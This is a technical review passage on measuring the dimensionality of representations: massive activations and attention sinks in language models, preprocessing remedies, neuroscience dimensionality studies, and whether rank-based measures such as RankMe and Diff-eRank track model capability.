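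The unit of these entropies is unclear, because the text reports them in bits but some figures are labelled "normalized entropy", which usually means a fraction of the maximum. If 0.5 is in bits, the effective rank after the deletion was only 1.4, perhaps because the uncentred tokens share a large mean. If it is a fraction of the maximum, the effective rank for a 200-token prompt would be about 14. The drop disappears in either case, but much more structure remains in the second.

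The experiment does not show whether the other tokens are compressed too. Deleting the massive activation also removed the attention sinks, which probably changed the other tokens' states. A simpler check would leave the model unchanged and drop the first token's row before computing the entropy. With that row included, the entropy contains almost no information about the other tokens. If the first token's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, the entropy is 0.011 bits when the other 511 vectors point in orthogonal directions and 0.006 bits when they all point in the same direction.

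Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that models use massive activations to compress information in the middle layers, where simple classifiers often work best. The drop in entropy alone can't support this, because it would occur even if the other tokens kept all their variety.

A massive first token also makes entropy depend on prompt length, because M stays the same as the prompt grows while R increases with every token. If the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of the others and all the vectors are perpendicular, the entropy is 0.03 bits for a 20-token prompt and 0.29 bits for a 200-token one, regardless of the prompts' content.

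Averaging the tokens of each prompt doesn't avoid the problem, because the average still contains the massive vector divided by the number of tokens. If the massive vector has norm 1,000 and the other tokens' vectors have norm 1, it adds a vector of norm 10 to the average of a 100-token prompt and one of norm 5 to that of a 200-token prompt. In an equal mix of the two, the variance this creates along one direction is about 6, while everything else adds at most about 1, so the leading direction of the dataset would mostly reflect prompt length.

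These findings are compatible with the isotropy of the large Pythia models. In a 512-token prompt, only about 0.4% of random pairs include the first token, so that token hardly affects the mean cosine similarity, but it can account for almost all of the squared length. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found the mid-layer drop in the Pythia family too.

### Why models produce massive activations

Several papers from 2026 explain how these values arise. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early feed-forward blocks create them. In Llama 2 7B, each affected unit receives approximately

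λ × (s · h)²

where h is the token's normalised hidden state, λ is a very large constant and s is a direction that all the affected units nearly share. A token whose state lines up with s therefore sets off all of these units at once, in nearly fixed proportions. Later blocks add comparatively little to these units, so the values persist until blocks near the end add values of the opposite sign and cancel them.

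The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and that map turns it towards s. In each of seven models, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks can also produce massive activations, because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

Before each block, the model rescales every hidden state to a standard length. A state with a few enormous values then becomes nearly the same vector regardless of the token it came from. Sun and colleagues therefore describe massive activations as implicit parameters, meaning that the model stores a constant in the first token, which later layers can use. Because of the rescaling, a spectrum of the raw hidden states gives the first token more weight than it has in the next block's input.

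A constant vector makes an attention sink easy to build, and massive activations tend to appear before the sink. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that they appear two layers before it in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces sinks to a single layer where the first token's vector grows abruptly and becomes almost identical across inputs.

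But sinks don't require massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs. In the table, perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
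| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but normalising only queries and keys at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Each unit squashed separately instead of normalising | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Learned gate for each attention channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Among models with perplexities of 10.0 and 10.1, the largest activation varies more than 400-fold, from 92 to 38,470. The spectrum depends on squared activations, and the square of the largest varies about 175,000-fold. Two models that predict text equally well can therefore have very different effective ranks in their middle layers, unless the lengths of other tokens' activation vectors change proportionally. Sun and colleagues didn't compute spectra, so this is an inference, but it is a strong reason not to compare raw activations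 across models with different normalisation.

The results also explain why deleting the massive activation removed the sinks in Llama 3 8B. A finished model relies on the constant, whereas a model trained without massive activations forms sinks another way. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* supports this with an intervention. Even with massive activations completely suppressed, removing the sink token's value vector (what other tokens receive when they attend to it) restored the sinks. The paper argues that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between those tokens and the sink.

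A very long first token may also help training. A token that many later tokens attend to collects their gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust the weights. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proves that the normalisation step shrinks the gradient reaching a token in proportion to the token's length. The first token's great length can therefore limit the gradient it accumulates.

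McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) tested this in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* by removing large units one at a time. The product of gradient size and token length stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, as the theory predicts. The gradient depends on the length of the whole token rather than on any particular unit. They also found that the largest value peaks at roughly one over the square root of the weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that a model without weight decay had activations three times as large as the standard model's.

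McClendon and colleagues compared three Pythia-410M models trained with different random seeds, and the three largest units were completely different in each. Researchers therefore need a new list of units to exclude for each trained model, even if the architecture is the same.

The pattern across layers also depends on the architecture. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines models in which most layers use a form of attention that takes less compute. When ordinary attention layers are rare, the massive activations appear as separate spikes just before each of them. As ordinary attention layers become more common, the spikes merge into the usual plateau. The entropy curve for a model with few ordinary attention layers could therefore have several narrow dips instead of one broad valley.

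### What each remedy discards

The right preprocessing depends on which distortion is present.

| Remedy | Offset shared by all tokens | One high-variance unit | One massive token | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop massive tokens | Remains | Remains | Gone | The states of those tokens |
| Centre | Gone | Remains | Remains | The mean state |
| Standardise each unit | Gone | Gone | Mostly gone | Differences in variance between units |
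| Scale each token to length one | Remains | Reduced | Mostly gone | Differences in length between tokens |
| Centre, then remove the top directions | Gone | Gone | Gone | Everything along those directions |

Dropping the first token discards the least information. In a model that processes text from left to right, the first token's state can't depend on later tokens, so if every prompt starts with the same special token, that state is identical in all of them and contains no information about the text. Dropping only the first token may not be enough, though, because punctuation can also have massive activations, and McClendon and colleagues found that the sink isn't always in first position. It is safer to look for tokens whose activation vectors have extremely large norms, drop those, and report how many there were.

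Centring is essential for removing a shared offset but does almost nothing about a massive activation vector on a single token. In a prompt of 512 tokens, that vector adds only 1/512 of itself to the mean, so subtracting the mean removes about 0.2% of the squared length it contributes.

Standardising works on both, as long as only a few units are massive on the same token. However, it shrinks the variation among all the other tokens in those units to almost nothing. It also gives nearly inactive units as much weight as active ones, which can inflate the count with noise.

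Timkey and van Schijndel compared some of these remedies by how well the corrected cosine similarities matched human ratings of word similarity. Standardising was the most reliable and helped everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Replacing values with their ranks helped in every layer, though often less. Removing the top seven directions usually helped but failed in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. After correction, the last layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones, so their apparent decline had come from a few units. These results concern cosine similarity and don't establish which remedy makes effective rank a better guide to behaviour.

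Removing the top directions is the riskiest option. It automatically raises the participation ratio, so a higher value afterwards is not evidence that the removal has uncovered the true dimensionality. It can also delete the information a researcher is looking for.

In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight small models on five binary classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They then tried to do each task by checking only whether the value of the highest-variance unit was above or below a threshold.

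| Model | Average accuracy, full model | Average accuracy, one unit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.9% | 79.7% |
| ALBERT | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 80.1% | 74.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 84.7% | 75.0% |
| BERT | 83.6% | 69.4% |
| RoBERTa | 88.2% | 71.2% |

In GPT-2, one unit did almost as well on average as the whole model. Performance varied widely between tasks, however. Pythia-410M's top unit matched the full model at 91.4% on one task but scored 47.7%, below chance, on another.

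This is compatible with the finding that dominant units barely affect GPT-2's predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel studied word prediction in pretrained models, while Rudman and colleagues studied classification after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning kept GPT-2's three largest outlier units and increased their variance, and the fine-tuned model apparently uses them for the new task. A threshold test also shows only that the answer can be predicted from one unit, and other units may contain the same information.

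For a fine-tuned GPT-2, removing the leading directions before computing a spectrum would probably discard much of what separates the classes. Standardising would keep that information but give the highest-variance unit no more weight in the spectrum than any other. A unit's variance rank also doesn't reliably show whether it is safe to remove. On a question-answer matching task, predictions from BERT's highest-variance unit alone lost more than a fifth of the full model's accuracy, while predictions from its fifth-highest alone lost only 0.6%. Researchers can compute the statistics with and without the top directions, and if a result appears in only one version, they should check what those directions encode before interpreting it.

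## What has neuroscience learned from measuring dimensionality?

In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues reported that activity in monkeys' prefrontal cortex, a region that supports working memory and planning, had fewer dimensions on trials where the animals went on to make a mistake. This is the closest precedent for inferring behaviour from dimensionality. Neuroscientists still disagree about how far the result generalises and whether brain activity is low-dimensional.

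### Fewer dimensions before a mistake

In the experiment, a monkey saw one object and then another, and had to remember both objects and their order through a delay. The experimenters used four objects and never repeated one within a sequence, which gives 12 sequences. In some blocks of trials the monkey then judged whether a new sequence matched the old one (recognition), and in others it looked at the two objects in the right order (recall). The 12 sequences across the two tasks make 24 conditions. Rigotti and colleagues analysed the responses of 237 neurons.

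The average response to a condition is a point in a space with one axis per neuron. They defined dimensionality as the smallest number of axes that can locate all 24 points, which is essentially the ordinary rank. Since noise makes the rank useless in practice, they estimated it from what a linear classifier could do. There are 2²⁴ ways to label 24 conditions with zeros and ones. They estimated how many of these labellings, N_c, a classifier could learn from some trials and reproduce on others, and took

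d = log₂ N_c

If every labelling works, d is 24.

A population's dimensionality depends on how its neurons combine features. Take two features with two values each, such as task type and one of two objects. If every neuron responds to one feature, or to a weighted sum of both, the four conditions form a parallelogram in a plane. There are 16 ways to give each condition one of two labels, and a linear boundary can produce all but the two that group opposite corners together (the "exclusive or", or XOR). Adding a neuron that responds to only one combination moves that corner out of the plane, which makes all 16 possible. Rigotti and colleagues call such responses nonlinear mixed selectivity.

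Dimensionality (d) was high during the delay after the second object. It reached its maximum of 24 after the researchers added artificial neurons, which they made by swapping the object labels on recorded ones. Simulated neurons that each responded to a single feature gave fewer than 8 dimensions.

The comparison with errors used only the recall task, because the monkeys made too few mistakes in recognition. That left 12 conditions and 121 neurons with enough error trials. On correct trials d was close to 12, and on error trials it was significantly lower. The numbers of correct and error trials differed by less than 4%, and changes in firing rate, single-neuron variability and how sparsely the neurons fired did not explain the drop.

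A classifier could identify both objects as accurately from error trials as from correct ones, so the monkeys had apparently not forgotten what they saw. The gap in dimensionality between correct and error trials remained when the researchers subtracted the linear part of every neuron's response, but disappeared when they subtracted the nonlinear part. They inferred that nonlinear mixing helps later neurons produce the right response, and that mistakes follow when something disrupts it.

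The evidence is correlational, and a lapse of attention could have caused both the mistakes and the drop in dimensionality. The measure also requires a label for every condition and many trials of each, and it can't be computed for a single trial because it combines neurons from different recording sessions. Dimensionality predicts behaviour here only in the sense that it differs between two groups of trials, which is much weaker than detecting a mistake as it happens.

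Later results are mixed. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes mice in a navigation task where the rewarded direction depended on an XOR of two cues. In retrosplenial cortex, the average cell had 86% less information about that combination on error trials. The drop was smaller in two other areas, one of them primary visual cortex. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found no drop in monkeys. In prefrontal cortex, the F statistic for the interaction between task variables averaged 0.95 on correct trials and 0.96 on error trials. But an F statistic averages about 1 when there is no effect, so this matched sample may have had no measurable interaction to lose, which makes it a weak test of Rigotti's claim. None of these results shows that errors lower dimensionality in general.

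### A simple task allows few dimensions

Rigotti's d could not exceed 24, because the experiment had 24 conditions. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, extended this kind of limit to tasks that vary continuously. They wanted to explain why, in 20 experiments on insects, rodents and monkeys, only 1 to 12 dimensions captured much of the variance in recordings of 20 to 993 neurons.

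Consider a monkey reaching towards a target for a time T. The pattern of activity across neurons needs a time of about τ to change appreciably, so it can turn in a new direction only about T/τ times. If the monkey reaches in every direction around a circle, the same argument applies to the angle. Activity changes appreciably only when the angle changes by about Δ radians, so there is room for about 2π/Δ distinct patterns. The product of the two, with a constant of √(2/π) for each, gives what Gao and colleagues call the neural task complexity:

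NTC = 4T / (τΔ)

They prove that the participation ratio of trial-averaged activity cannot exceed the NTC or the number of recorded neurons, whichever is smaller. For P unrelated stimuli, the NTC is P.

They applied this to recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys that reached in eight directions for about 600 milliseconds.

| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded | 109 | 42 |
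| τ (milliseconds) | 126 | 146 |
| Δ (radians) | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| Neural task complexity | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Participation ratio | 7.1 | 4.6 |

The theory predicts that recording all of the roughly 500 million neurons in motor cortex would give at most 10.5 and 8.6 dimensions for the two monkeys, if the unrecorded neurons behave like the recorded ones. This couldn't be tested directly, but discarding up to two thirds of monkey H's recorded neurons or half of monkey G's barely changed the participation ratio. Analysing shorter stretches of the reach, by contrast, lowered it roughly in proportion to T/τ.

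The meaning of a low participation ratio depends on how it compares with the number of recorded neurons and the NTC. If it is close to the number of neurons, the experimenter should record more neurons. If it is close to the NTC, only a richer task can raise it. The circuit itself appears to be restricting the activity only if the ratio is far below both. Gao and colleagues give an example of such a circuit, whose activity changes quickly but is amplified along a few directions and suppressed along the rest.

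They conclude that motor cortex is about as high-dimensional as the task and the smoothness of its activity allow. That is somewhat overstated, since the measured values are 68% and 53% of the limit. The limit (the NTC) depends on the neurons as well as the task, because τ and Δ come from neural activity. A brain region whose activity changes slowly would have a low NTC whatever the animal was doing.

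Recording a random subset of neurons can also preserve the shape of the activity, not only its dimensionality. If the activity is randomly oriented relative to the neurons' axes, recording such a subset acts like a random projection. The number of neurons needed to preserve all distances between activity patterns to within a fraction ε then grows with the number of task variables, the logarithm of the NTC and 1/ε². A few hundred neurons can therefore give a fairly accurate picture of the activity during a simple task. The guarantee fails if a few neurons carry most of the signal, because a random subset will probably miss them.

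### A 1/n spectrum in mouse visual cortex

If simple tasks explain low dimensionality, a rich set of stimuli should raise it. Carsen Stringer and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019). They showed awake mice about 2,800 natural images, twice each, while imaging the activity of about 10,000 neurons in primary visual cortex.

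Most of a neuron's activity on any one trial has nothing to do with the image, so an ordinary spectrum would mix signal with noise. They separated the two with cross-validated principal component analysis. The method finds a direction u from the responses to one presentation of the images. It then projects both presentations onto that direction and averages the product over images:

signal variance along u ≈ average of (u · r₁) × (u · r₂)

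where r₁ and r₂ are the centred responses to the same image on the two presentations. As in Chun and colleagues' correction for noise, anything independent between presentations averages out of the product.

The variance of the nth component fell off almost exactly as 1/n, which corresponds to a spectral exponent α close to 1. This power law persisted after the researchers removed the power-law spectrum that natural images themselves have. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* later found an exponent near 1 in macaque visual cortex too, though from only 166 neurons.

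Stringer and colleagues explain the exponent as a compromise. A code carries the most information when its spectrum is flat, because then no two directions duplicate each other. But a flat spectrum gives a lot of variance to components that change rapidly with the stimulus, so two nearly identical images could evoke very different responses.

One can see where the limit comes from in the case of a single stimulus variable, such as the orientation of a grating. The ith component then oscillates about i times over the full range, so a small change in orientation moves it by an amount proportional to i. Its contribution to the squared change is i² times its variance, or i^(2 − α). These contributions add up to a finite number only if α is greater than 3. With d stimulus variables there are many more slow oscillations to use up first, so the ith component oscillates only about i^(1/d) times,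 and the condition becomes

α > 1 + 2/d

Natural images vary in so many ways that d is very large and the limit is close to 1. The measured exponent is therefore about what it would be if the code were as high-dimensional as it can be while remaining smooth. The theory also predicts exponents above 1.25 for images restricted to eight dimensions, above 1.5 for images restricted to four, and above 3 for gratings. The measured exponents were above the limit in each case.

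The smoothness theorem sets a lower limit on α if the code is smooth. It doesn't show that evolution or learning pushed α down to that limit, and an exponent near 1 has other possible explanations.

### The re-estimate

That interpretation depends on whether α is 1 or slightly more. In *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Pospisil and Pillow (2024) argue that cross-validated principal component analysis estimates α incorrectly.

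The method can get the signal spectrum wrong because it chooses the directions of greatest total variance, signal plus noise, and only afterwards removes the noise from the variance along them. Suppose the signal has variances of 4 and 1 along two perpendicular axes, while the noise has variances of 1 and 4 along the same axes and is correlated between them. The total variance is 5 along each axis, so the noise correlation puts the leading directions at 45 degrees to the axes. The signal variance along each of those directions is 2.5. Even with unlimited data, the method would give 2.5 and 2.5, a flat spectrum, instead of the true 4 and 1.

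Pospisil and Pillow estimate the spectrum without choosing directions. They derive unbiased estimates of the averages of the signal eigenvalues, their squares, their cubes and so on, then search for the spectrum that best fits these estimates. In simulations with little noise, both methods recovered the right exponent. Pospisil and Pillow then simulated data that matched Stringer's seven recordings but had a known power law. On these data, the older method gave exponents that were too low, especially when signal and noise pointed in unrelated directions, while the new method was accurate.

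On the real recordings, the new method favoured a broken power law. The first eigenvalues fall slowly, and the later ones fall about 20% faster than 1/n. The population code would then be comfortably smoother than the limit requires.

Twenty per cent sounds minor, but it decides whether dimensionality has a ceiling. For pure power laws, the participation ratios are:

| Number of directions | α = 1 | α = 1.2 |
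|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 58 | 17 |
| 1,000,000 | 126 | 20 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 23 |

Pospisil and Pillow also emphasise that about ten dominant components hold roughly 30% of the variance. This figure alone does little to distinguish the two accounts, since an exact 1/n law over 10,000 directions would also put 30% in the first ten. The accounts differ in the tail, where Pospisil and Pillow's method is weak. The researcher must choose the form of the spectrum before fitting it, and the smallest eigenvalues have little influence on averages of high powers of the eigenvalues.

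Other analyses still support a long power law. *Spatial-scale invariant properties of visual cortex in mammals* uses another estimator and finds a power law over more than 1,000 dimensions in both humans and mice. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* finds one in human brain scans over nearly four orders of magnitude, in dimensions that different people share. These results conflict with Pospisil and Pillow's only if the exponent in the tail is really 1, because a broken power law also extends over all the available directions.

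*Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* tested whether Stringer's data could lie on a low-dimensional surface that curves through many dimensions. Its nonlinear estimator gave an intrinsic dimension of about 150, close to the participation ratio, so the data are high-dimensional by both linear and nonlinear measures. The estimate fell to about 15 with a random 32 of the 2,800 images. The mice and neurons were the same, so the drop illustrates Gao's point that the stimuli limit the dimensionality one can measure.

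### Does it keep growing with more neurons?

Jason Manley and colleagues (2024) imaged far more neurons, up to a million across the mouse cortex, while the animals behaved spontaneously. To count only reliable dimensions, they split the neurons into two groups, looked for patterns the groups shared, and checked those patterns on a part of the recording they hadn't used. The number of reliable dimensions kept growing with the number of neurons, with no sign of levelling off.

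This doesn't contradict Gao's theorem, because the theorem covers responses averaged over repeats of a fixed task. Spontaneous behaviour has no repeats to average over, and the experimenter hasn't restricted what the animal does.

*Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* reaches an apparently opposite conclusion from recordings in many brain areas. It finds that the participation ratio grows more slowly than the number of neurons and then saturates. The arithmetic is simple if all N neurons have the same variance and the average squared correlation between two of them is c:

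participation ratio = N / (1 + (N − 1)c)

With c = 0.01, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.1 in either direction, 10 neurons give 9.2 dimensions, 100 give 50, 1,000 give 91, and no number gives more than 100. At small N the growth looks linear, which is what Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, observed in small groups of neurons in rats. Linear growth at that scale cannot distinguish a ceiling from unlimited growth. (They also found slower growth while the rats were responding to a stimulus than between trials.)

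The saturation depends on c staying constant as the population grows. That is plausible within one local circuit, but less so when the added neurons come from other parts of the cortex.

Studies also differ in how they measure dimensionality. Manley and colleagues found that half of the variance lay in 16 dimensions, which correlated with behaviour. Those 16 contribute at least 0.5²/16 to the sum of squared variance shares, so the participation ratio, which is the reciprocal of that sum, cannot exceed 64, however many dimensions the other half occupies. But the number of reliable dimensions in the same recording rises with every added neuron. Part of that rise may come from better detection, because averaging over more neurons reveals weak patterns that were already there.

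Much, but not all, of the dispute between low- and high-dimensional accounts of the brain is of this kind. The best evidence on the low-dimensional side is causal. In 2014 Patrick Sadtler and colleagues had monkeys control a cursor with neural activity recorded by electrodes in motor cortex, then changed how that activity moved the cursor. Within a session, the monkeys learned the new rule much better when it required only combinations of their usual activity patterns than when it required other patterns. So the leading dimensions constrain what an animal can quickly learn, in addition to describing most of the variance.

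Researchers who argue that neural activity is high-dimensional can reply that a motor task with a few targets would never have revealed more dimensions, and that small components are reproducible across repeats and even across people. But they mostly haven't shown that the brain uses these components. The additional dimensions Manley found had no immediate relation to behaviour or sensory input. They might support computations that nobody was measuring, or they might be reliable activity with little effect on anything.

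The appropriate dimensionality also depends partly on the purpose of the measurement. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, compares the problem to a newspaper article folded into a paper crane. Pointing to the crane's wings takes three dimensions, but the article can be read in two once the paper is unfolded.

### Do high-dimensional networks predict the brain better?

Neuroscientists also use artificial networks as models of the visual system. They show the same images to a network and to an animal or a person, then fit a regression that predicts the brain's responses from the network's activations. If the brain compresses images into a few dimensions, the networks that best predict its responses should be low-dimensional too.

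Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, found the reverse. Networks with a higher participation ratio tended to better predict responses to new images in both monkey recordings and human brain scans. They were also better at learning new categories, as expected from Sorscher and colleagues' theory of few-shot learning.

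Colin Conwell and colleagues published a comparison of 224 networks in the same year and found that dimensionality was a poor guide to how well a trained network predicted brain activity. The images a network had been trained on mattered more than its architecture or training objective.

The choice of networks probably explains most of the disagreement. Elmoznino and Bonner included untrained networks and ones trained on narrow tasks, such as estimating depth, alongside good image classifiers. Such a mix can produce a strong correlation between dimensionality and brain prediction even if the two are unrelated among comparable networks. Suppose half the networks are trained, and these average four within-group standard deviations higher than the untrained half on both measures. Even if the measures are unrelated within each half, their correlation over the whole set is 0.8. A set of only strong,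 similar networks has the opposite problem, because dimensionality may vary too little for a real effect to be detected.

Both results can be right, because very low dimensionality seems to go with poor prediction, but among networks that have already learned a lot about images, higher dimensionality doesn't reliably go with better prediction. Neither comparison changed dimensionality while holding everything else fixed, so neither shows that higher dimensionality causes better prediction.

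Regression theory suggests why no simple rule should hold. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023) applies the kernel regression theory that Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan developed in 2020, with the brain's responses as the target. Each direction in the network's activations contributes an error that, up to a common factor, is

Eᵢ = Wᵢ × (κ / (Pηᵢ + κ))²

where ηᵢ, P and κ are, as before, the eigenvalue, the number of examples (here images) and a constant, and Wᵢ is the share of the brain response's variance that lies along direction i. Alignment therefore matters here too. A steep spectrum works well when the brain's responses lie along the network's leading directions, and a flatter one does better when they are spread over hundreds.

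The paper then splits the total error into R × √D. R is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, and D is their participation ratio, computed as before but from errors instead of variances. An error of 0.3 along one direction gives R = 0.3 and D = 1, while the same total error spread equally over nine directions gives R = 0.1 and D = 9. Networks that predicted visual cortex about equally well had quite different values of R and D, so a prediction score alone does not show how a network resembles the brain.

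A more recent result from the same laboratory further complicates Elmoznino and Bonner's finding in favour of high dimensionality. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) looked for dimensions shared by many networks that were built and trained differently. They could reduce each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions with little effect on its representational similarity to the brain. This needn't contradict the earlier finding, because the two papers score networks differently. Representational similarity compares the distances between pairs of images, which depend mostly on high-variance directions, whereas a regression can amplify a low-variance direction if that improves its predictions. Lampinen and colleagues warn that the mismatch they found between a feature's variance and its importance could also bias such comparisons.

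### Brains and artificial networks

Unrecorded neurons and varying responses to the same image are mostly problems for brain recordings, so researchers who study language models rarely need cross-validated components or their replacement. The smoothness limit also doesn't apply directly to language models, because it assumes stimuli that can change by arbitrarily small amounts, and text changes by whole tokens. There is therefore no reason to treat an exponent of 1 as a target for these models.

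Gao's limit is about measurement, so it applies to any system. If prompts differ only in which country they name, low dimensionality may reflect the narrow task and not the model. A model's wrong answers can also look low-dimensional simply because they cluster on a few topics. Rigotti and colleagues avoided this by comparing correct and error trials over the same 12 conditions, with nearly equal numbers of trials. They also checked that overall activity and variability had not changed. A comparison of a language model's right and wrong answers needs the same precautions.

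## Do spectral statistics track capability?

A link between effective rank and capability can mean three different things, depending on whether a researcher compares several models, several layers of one model, or several sets of inputs to one layer. Evidence about one comparison doesn't carry over to the others. In one experiment described below, each of three Llama models gave more varied vectors to questions it answered correctly than to those it got wrong. Yet on most of the same tests, the largest of the three gave less varied vectors than the middle one. (Comparisons between training checkpoints are a separate matter, which the next section covers.)

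### RankMe and Diff-eRank

RankMe was developed for self-supervised learning on images, in which a network learns from unlabelled pictures, for instance by giving two crops of the same photograph similar vectors. A network could do this without learning anything useful by giving every photograph the same vector. Researchers call this failure collapse, and it can be partial, with the vectors confined to a few directions. Garrido and colleagues proposed RankMe in 2023 to detect collapse without labels. In their experiments, choosing training settings with RankMe gave almost the same accuracy as choosing them with labelled data.

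The RankMe paper compared runs of one method, which is much easier than comparing arbitrary models. It also computed RankMe on the output of the projector, a small network that developers add for training and then discard. As Arputharaj and colleagues point out, public releases rarely include the projector, so anyone comparing released models usually has to apply RankMe to a different layer.

Wei and colleagues took the opposite view of what a good model looks like. They argue that training strips redundant information from a text's representation, so a better model should have a much lower effective rank than its untrained copy. Diff-eRank is the size of that drop. They computed it for OPT, a family of language models, on two multiple-choice tests:

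| OPT model | PIQA accuracy | PIQA Diff-eRank | OpenBookQA accuracy | OpenBookQA Diff-eRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 61.9% | 4.65 | 27.6% | 1.41 |
| 1.3B | 71.4% | 6.29 | 33.2% | 2.14 |
| 2.7B | 73.3% | 6.77 | 37.0% | 2.34 |
| 6.7B | 75.6% | 6.95 | 36.0% | 2.28 |
| 13B | 76.7% | 7.27 | 36.6% | 3.03 |

On PIQA, which tests everyday physical knowledge, Diff-eRank ranks the five models correctly, but so does parameter count. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, the three largest models score within one percentage point of each other, too close to rank with a few hundred questions.

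Diff-eRank also rose with size in two other families, Cerebras-GPT and OpenELM. But almost everything rises with size within a family, including width, and width alone can raise the untrained model's effective rank. For 150 tokens of pure noise, the effective rank is about 136 at a width of 768 units, as in the smallest OPT model, and 148 at a width of 5,120, as in the largest.

The trend also depends on the layer. On a set of instruction texts, Diff-eRank at the last layer rose from 54 in the smallest OPT model to 90 in the largest. At the first layer it fell from 73 to 42, and at the middle layer it fell from 88 to 52 and then rose to 74. Wei and colleagues take this as a reason to use the last layer, since it combines the processing of all the earlier layers. The results also mean that a larger model doesn't necessarily compress its input more at other layers.

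A high rank counts as good in RankMe and a low rank counts as good in Diff-eRank, so it isn't safe to assume in advance which one indicates a more capable model. The two measures don't strictly contradict each other, because RankMe describes how vectors differ between images and Diff-eRank describes how they differ between the tokens of one text.

### 260 vision models

The broadest test so far, by Arputharaj and colleagues, covers 260 pretrained image models and six image datasets. For each pairing, they fitted a linear classifier to the model's final features by regularised least squares and measured its accuracy. They then compared accuracy with each label-free measure using Spearman correlations, which depend only on how the models rank. Because many of the models are closely related, they resampled whole groups of similar ones when judging significance.

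| Dataset | RankMe | RankMe divided by width | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 0.24 | −0.14 (n.s.) | −0.60 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 0.22 | −0.05 (n.s.) | −0.63 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 0.38 | −0.10 (n.s.) | −0.37 |
| Flowers-102 (species) | 0.09 (n.s.) | −0.20 (n.s.) | −0.76 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | 0.46 | 0.01 (n.s.) | −0.18 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.42 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

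(n.s. = not statistically significant)

RankMe's correlations are weak to moderate, and width seems to account for most of them. A wider network can score higher with the same spectral shape. Dividing the score by width removed the correlation on four of the five datasets where RankMe had one, and reversed it on EuroSAT.

These pooled figures partly hide the effect of width, because width tracks a network's size well within an architecture but poorly across architectures. For example, a ResNet-50 has 24 million parameters and outputs 2,048 features, while a ViT-Base has 86 million and outputs only 768. Among the 63 RegNet networks, RankMe's correlation with accuracy ranged from 0.70 to 0.94. Dividing RankMe by width lowered that range to −0.83 to 0.12. Across four architectures and six datasets, RankMe was a significant positive predictor of accuracy in 23 of the 24 combinations. After division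 by width, it was a significant positive predictor in one combination and a significant negative predictor in eight.

RankMe ranks networks of one architecture fairly well, but perhaps only because wide networks tend to be large. Anyone using it this way should check that it ranks them better than width alone, which is easy to look up. The same caution applies to language models, since Jha and Reagen found that the effective rank of feed-forward activations grew almost in proportion to width.

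Dividing RankMe by width doesn't fully correct for width, however. If the eigenvalues fall as 1/i², RankMe is about 180 for 1,000 features and 425 for 4,000, so the ratio drops from 18% to 11% even though the spectrum has the same shape. If wider networks are also more accurate, this drop alone would produce a negative correlation between the ratio and accuracy, which may explain some of the eight negative results. Comparing networks of equal width would avoid both problems.

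Intrinsic dimension was the only measure with a significant correlation on all six datasets, and lower was better. A plausible reason is that a good classifier's features collapse each category into a compact shape that few coordinates can describe. Model size doesn't explain most of this. After controlling for the number of parameters, the correlation was −0.67 on ImageNet, −0.66 on Flowers-102, −0.43 on CIFAR-100 and −0.21 on Food-101, though it vanished on Places-365. (ImageNet is a weak test, because most of the networks had trained on it.)

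Even intrinsic dimension isn't a reliable guide to accuracy within every group of networks. It had no significant correlation with accuracy among ResNets on four of the six datasets, or among supervised networks on three. Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that label-free measures should be used with caution, and should not be used to rank different architectures against each other.

The spectral exponent, α, did worst at tracking capability. Under an earlier proposal, features are best when α is close to 1. On Flowers-102, the correlation between α and accuracy was about 0.3 when the fit stopped at 90% of the spectrum, but about −0.3 when it stopped halfway. Both correlations were statistically significant, and there is no good theoretical reason to prefer either range.

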